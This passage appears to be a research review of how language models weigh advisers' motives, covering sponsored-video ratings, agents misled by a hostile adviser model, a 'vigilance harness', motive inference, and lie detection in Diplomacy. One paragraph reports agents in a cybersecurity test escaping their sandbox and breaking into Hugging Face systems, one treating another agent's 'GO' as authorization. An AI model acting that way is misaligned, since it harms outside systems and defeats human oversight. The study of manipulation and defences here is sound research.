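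The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did worse, especially when they were helping someone else. DeepSeek-R1's ratings correlated with the rational model's at 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but at −0.14 when a user received the recommendation and asked DeepSeek-R1 about it, as a customer might ask about her mechanic's advice. In the second case, it was no longer taking the adviser's motives into account. The correlations for o1 and o3-mini fell by about 0.1 between the two cases.

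### Sponsored videos

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the sponsorship, and how far viewers could trust the channel to care about their wellbeing.

The correlations with the rational model now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The researchers then added an instruction to consider why the channel was recommending the product, including its intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight. The largest increase, for GPT-4o, was from −0.01 to 0.31, still far below the correlations for the short stories.

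Part of the fall may come from the test itself. The advisers in the short stories differed widely in closeness and incentives. Every YouTube segment was a paid promotion by a channel the model probably knew little about, so the trust and incentive ratings may have varied much less. Correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary less, even if the listener is just as careful. Nobody tested people on the same 300 segments, so it is unclear how well a typical viewer would have scored. The improvement from the added sentence is stronger evidence, because the segments stayed the same and only the prompt changed.

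*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that adapts the three experiments to translation teaching, reports a much larger improvement. The researchers prompted the language model to consider whether someone is deliberately teaching, whether the teacher cares more about immediate results or lasting understanding, and what the teacher gains. They report correlations of 0.94 with the rational model and 0.96 with people in structured scenarios, but 0.29 to 0.35 on real teaching material.

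These gains are doubtful. Chen and colleagues compare their method with ten language models on the structured scenarios and two on the real material. For those models, 46 of their correlations match Wu and colleagues' to three decimal places, even though the tasks and data are supposed to be different. New experiments would almost never reproduce so many numbers exactly. Without a genuine comparison on the same task, Chen and colleagues can't show that their prompts improve on ordinary ones.

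### Agents that act on advice

Robinson and colleagues tested six newer models as agents, which make decisions and act on them. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, the agent had to find a safe game download on websites, some of which carried viruses. In another, it had to choose the best of several marketplace listings and avoid a scam. In a third, it had to pick the one code change that repaired a security flaw.

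Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and advised the agent. The researchers instructed GPT-5 either to help or to mislead. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser, so unlike the listeners in the short stories, it had to infer the adviser's motives from the advice itself.

Without an adviser, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. The table shows approximate averages with one.

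| Agent | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 91% |
| Warned that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Using a "vigilance harness" | 67% | 74% |

Misleading advice lowered success more than helpful advice raised it. Success without advice did not significantly predict success with misleading advice, so being good at the task offered little protection. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 percentage points on website tasks but only 10 on coding tasks. There were 24 tasks, four of them on websites, so differences between individual models are much less certain than the overall effect.

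The agents could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), the ratings averaged −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the agents could evaluate advice but trusted it without doing so. Some trust was reasonable, because nobody had told the agents that the adviser might be hostile. But an agent that can recognize a harmful step when asked about it should be able to avoid it.

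The harness makes this evaluation part of every decision. It identifies the action the adviser wants, has the model rate that action without seeing the advice, and separately has it choose its own action. It also keeps a score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only when this score is higher than the agent's estimated chance of succeeding alone.

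With the settings in the experiment, a first piece of advice that the model rates *v*, where *v* is positive, changes the adviser's score to

0.5 + 0.25v².

If the agent would succeed alone 70% of the time, it follows this advice only when *v* is above 0.89. Advice with the average rating for helpful suggestions, 0.54, raises the score to just 0.57. The harness will therefore usually ignore the adviser in tasks with a single decision. This fits the results, in which agents with the harness did about as well as agents with no adviser, whichever kind of advice they received. Ignoring the adviser protects the agent from misleading advice but also loses it the benefit of good advice. An adviser could earn more trust in a longer task.

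An incident in July 2026 prompted this work. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it.

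### Motives behind actions

A listener that considers motives also has to infer them when nobody states them. Several studies have tested this inference using people's actions instead of their statements. One common test is the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect.

Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* that leading models predicted players' choices in another game almost as accurately as people did, but the models did not improve over repeated rounds. In the inspection game, they failed to recognize a player's motives, such as greed or dislike of risk, or to apply what they had seen of that player to a new situation.

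Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices. GPT-5 averaged 0.533 points per round, not significantly different from the human average of 0.545. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 because it shirked about 95% of the time, but its average rose to 0.556 when the researchers made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-5 also beat the human average at a version of rock-paper-scissors, and it did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did worse.

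The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. A player can win by tracking an opponent's habits without knowing whether greed or fear drives them, but needs to know the motive to predict what the opponent will do in a new game. Higher scores also don't always mean better predictions. In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, yet both earned more when they had to predict first. DeepSeek had shirked almost every time, so simply varying its choices may have helped.

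Language models may also underestimate malice. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about Dr Bauer, who learns that another doctor is billing an insurer for treatments he never gave. In most versions, Dr Bauer reports him. People and models rated Dr Bauer's possible motives from 1 to 6.

When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated self-interest about a point lower than people did and concern for others about a point higher. It also rated a wish to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower, depending on the version. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same directions on all three ratings.

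A model might register possible malice without reporting it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate how strongly a model's internal activity represents each motive. Gemma's ratings of self-interest and the wish to harm did not differ significantly from the probes' estimates, so there was little sign that it understated these motives. Its ratings of duty and concern for others were higher than the probes' estimates. Such simple formulas can miss some of what a model represents, and the researchers could use them only on Gemma because outsiders can't examine the internal activity of the Claude models.

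Gemma could recognize malice when the story gave a reason for it. When people explained in their own words why an employee in a similar story behaved as they did, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma mentioned this in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% when an added sentence said that the employee had a grudge.

People's suspicions may be wrong, so the gap doesn't prove that the models are too charitable. The stories are also about someone's actions, not whether to believe what they say. But the results fit what Wu and colleagues found with advice, where models used motives well when a short story stated them and poorly when they had to identify them in a transcript. A customer asking a model about her mechanic may therefore get a better answer if she mentions his commission.

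### Promises in Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy have to work out each other's motives for themselves. Seven players control countries on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by capturing 18. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Players need allies to make progress, but any ally may profit by attacking them later, and nothing enforces the promises they make to each other.

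Meta's CICERO, introduced in 2022, combines a language model with a planning system and plays the board game Diplomacy about as well as strong human players. It uses messages as evidence of what a player will do, but also factors in what the player would gain. Suppose Italy promises not to attack, and the conversation and the position of the pieces suggest odds of 4 to 1 that it will keep its word. If Italy would gain enough from attacking to triple the weight on that move, the odds fall to 4 to 3. CICERO then plans its own moves using the revised prediction.

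People lied to CICERO more once they knew it was an AI. A listener that has learned from games between people would then overestimate how often players keep their promises to it.

People don't always treat machines this way. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat, and in 84% when they could chat before each series of rounds. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with another person. Steady cooperation served both players well in this game, while Diplomacy can reward one well-timed betrayal.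 How honest people are with an AI may therefore depend more on what they stand to gain than on what they think of machines.

### Testing an offer by its cost

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses part of CICERO to warn human players about suspicious proposals. The method works out what each side would do under a proposal, then uses CICERO's estimates of future reward to calculate what would happen if the other player broke the agreement.

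In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia against Turkey. Italy's alternative is to attack Vienna. Austria's real plan is to take Trieste from Italy. The method asks three questions:

| Question | Difference in estimated reward |
|---|---|
| How much would Italy gain by helping instead of attacking, if Austria kept its word? | 0.054 |
| If Italy helps, how much worse off would it be if Austria broke its word? | 0.102 |
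| If Austria breaks its word, how much does it gain from Italy having helped? | 0.011 |

An offer is suspicious if it is tempting and if accepting it would hurt the recipient and benefit the sender should the sender be lying. A small neural network combines a number for each of these three factors with the wording of the message to estimate whether the message is a lie.

The researchers trained and tested this on 12 games between people who had marked their own lies. Of the 17,289 messages, 842 were lies. They compared the method with Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on 1,000 test messages, 80 of them lies. Llama received each message, a summary of the board and the moves CICERO expected the sender to make. The last row of the table gives results for the players themselves.

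| Who or what judged the messages | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Method using CICERO's estimates | 95% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 10% | 55% |
| Players who received the messages | 25% | 20% |

The method flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Llama flagged nearly half of all the messages, and its flags were hardly more accurate than chance, given that 8% of the test messages were lies. Llama is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how well a leading model would do now.

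Of the 61 lies the method missed, 41 contained no proposal it could evaluate, and it misread the proposal in the other 20. When the researchers corrected those errors by hand, the share of lies it caught rose only to 30%. The method therefore does little to catch lies that don't propose a particular move, such as false excuses or declarations of loyalty.

The method's only false alarm was a message from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The method detected Germany's motive to lie but could not detect that Germany had decided to be honest.

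Twenty flagged messages are too few to establish that the method is 95% accurate. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran it on a much larger collection of games between people and CICERO, where it flagged 1.4% of messages. Reviewers compared flagged promises with the orders players later gave, and judged 73% of these promises deceptive. The main comparison does not include a version that uses only the wording, so it is also unclear how much the three estimates contributed. The researchers have not yet tested whether warnings help people during a game.

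The method also needs reliable estimates of what each outcome is worth. CICERO can provide them because Diplomacy has fixed rules and limited moves. A customer testing her mechanic's offer this way would need to know what sound brakes, worn brakes and an unnecessary repair were each worth to both of them.

### Distraction and agreeableness

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why language models handle short stories better than realistic text. Neither has much direct evidence.

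Wu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail distracts the models from the speaker's motives. Their added sentence about intentions and incentives improved the models' answers without giving any new facts about the video or its sponsor, as one would expect if the models had been failing to use information they already had.

They also compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest, using that sentence for both. In four of the twelve comparisons, at least one correlation was zero to fourteen or more decimal places, probably because one set of ratings never varied. In the other eight, the correlation was higher for the short transcripts. For example, when GPT-4o judged the product for itself and answered directly, the correlation was 0.39 for short transcripts and almost exactly zero for long ones. But each quarter had only 75 transcripts, so chance could easily move a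 single correlation by 0.1, and several of the differences were about that size. Longer advertisements may also give more reasons to like a product, which would affect a model's rating even if nothing distracted it.

The other explanation is that training makes models too agreeable. RLHF can teach them to agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the same training may have made their agents too trusting, which would explain why the agents followed advice they could recognize as harmful. DeepSeek-R1's failure when helping a user also fits this explanation.

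Both results could be interpreted differently. Asking an agent to rate an action draws its attention to the consequences, so the agents may have overlooked the danger until someone asked. DeepSeek-R1 was judging advice from someone other than the user, and a model that has learned to agree with its user won't necessarily believe everyone the user talks to. Wu and colleagues also point out that models trained this way could discount advice in the simpler experiments.

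Wu and Shi's results are slight evidence that this later training is not the only cause. They also examined Gemma before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Its internal readings for a wish to harm were no higher than the finished model's, so the later training probably did not remove an earlier suspicion. This result covers one motive in one model, and overlooking malice is different from agreeing too readily.

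The most direct test of the second explanation would be to measure how a model treats advice before and after training on people's preferences, but none of these studies did this. The first explanation, distraction, would be easier to test. Researchers could add irrelevant details to the short stories, or cut the sponsored segments down to the recommendation and the payment, without telling the model to think about motives. If distraction is the problem, the models should do worse with the longer stories and better with the shorter advertisements.
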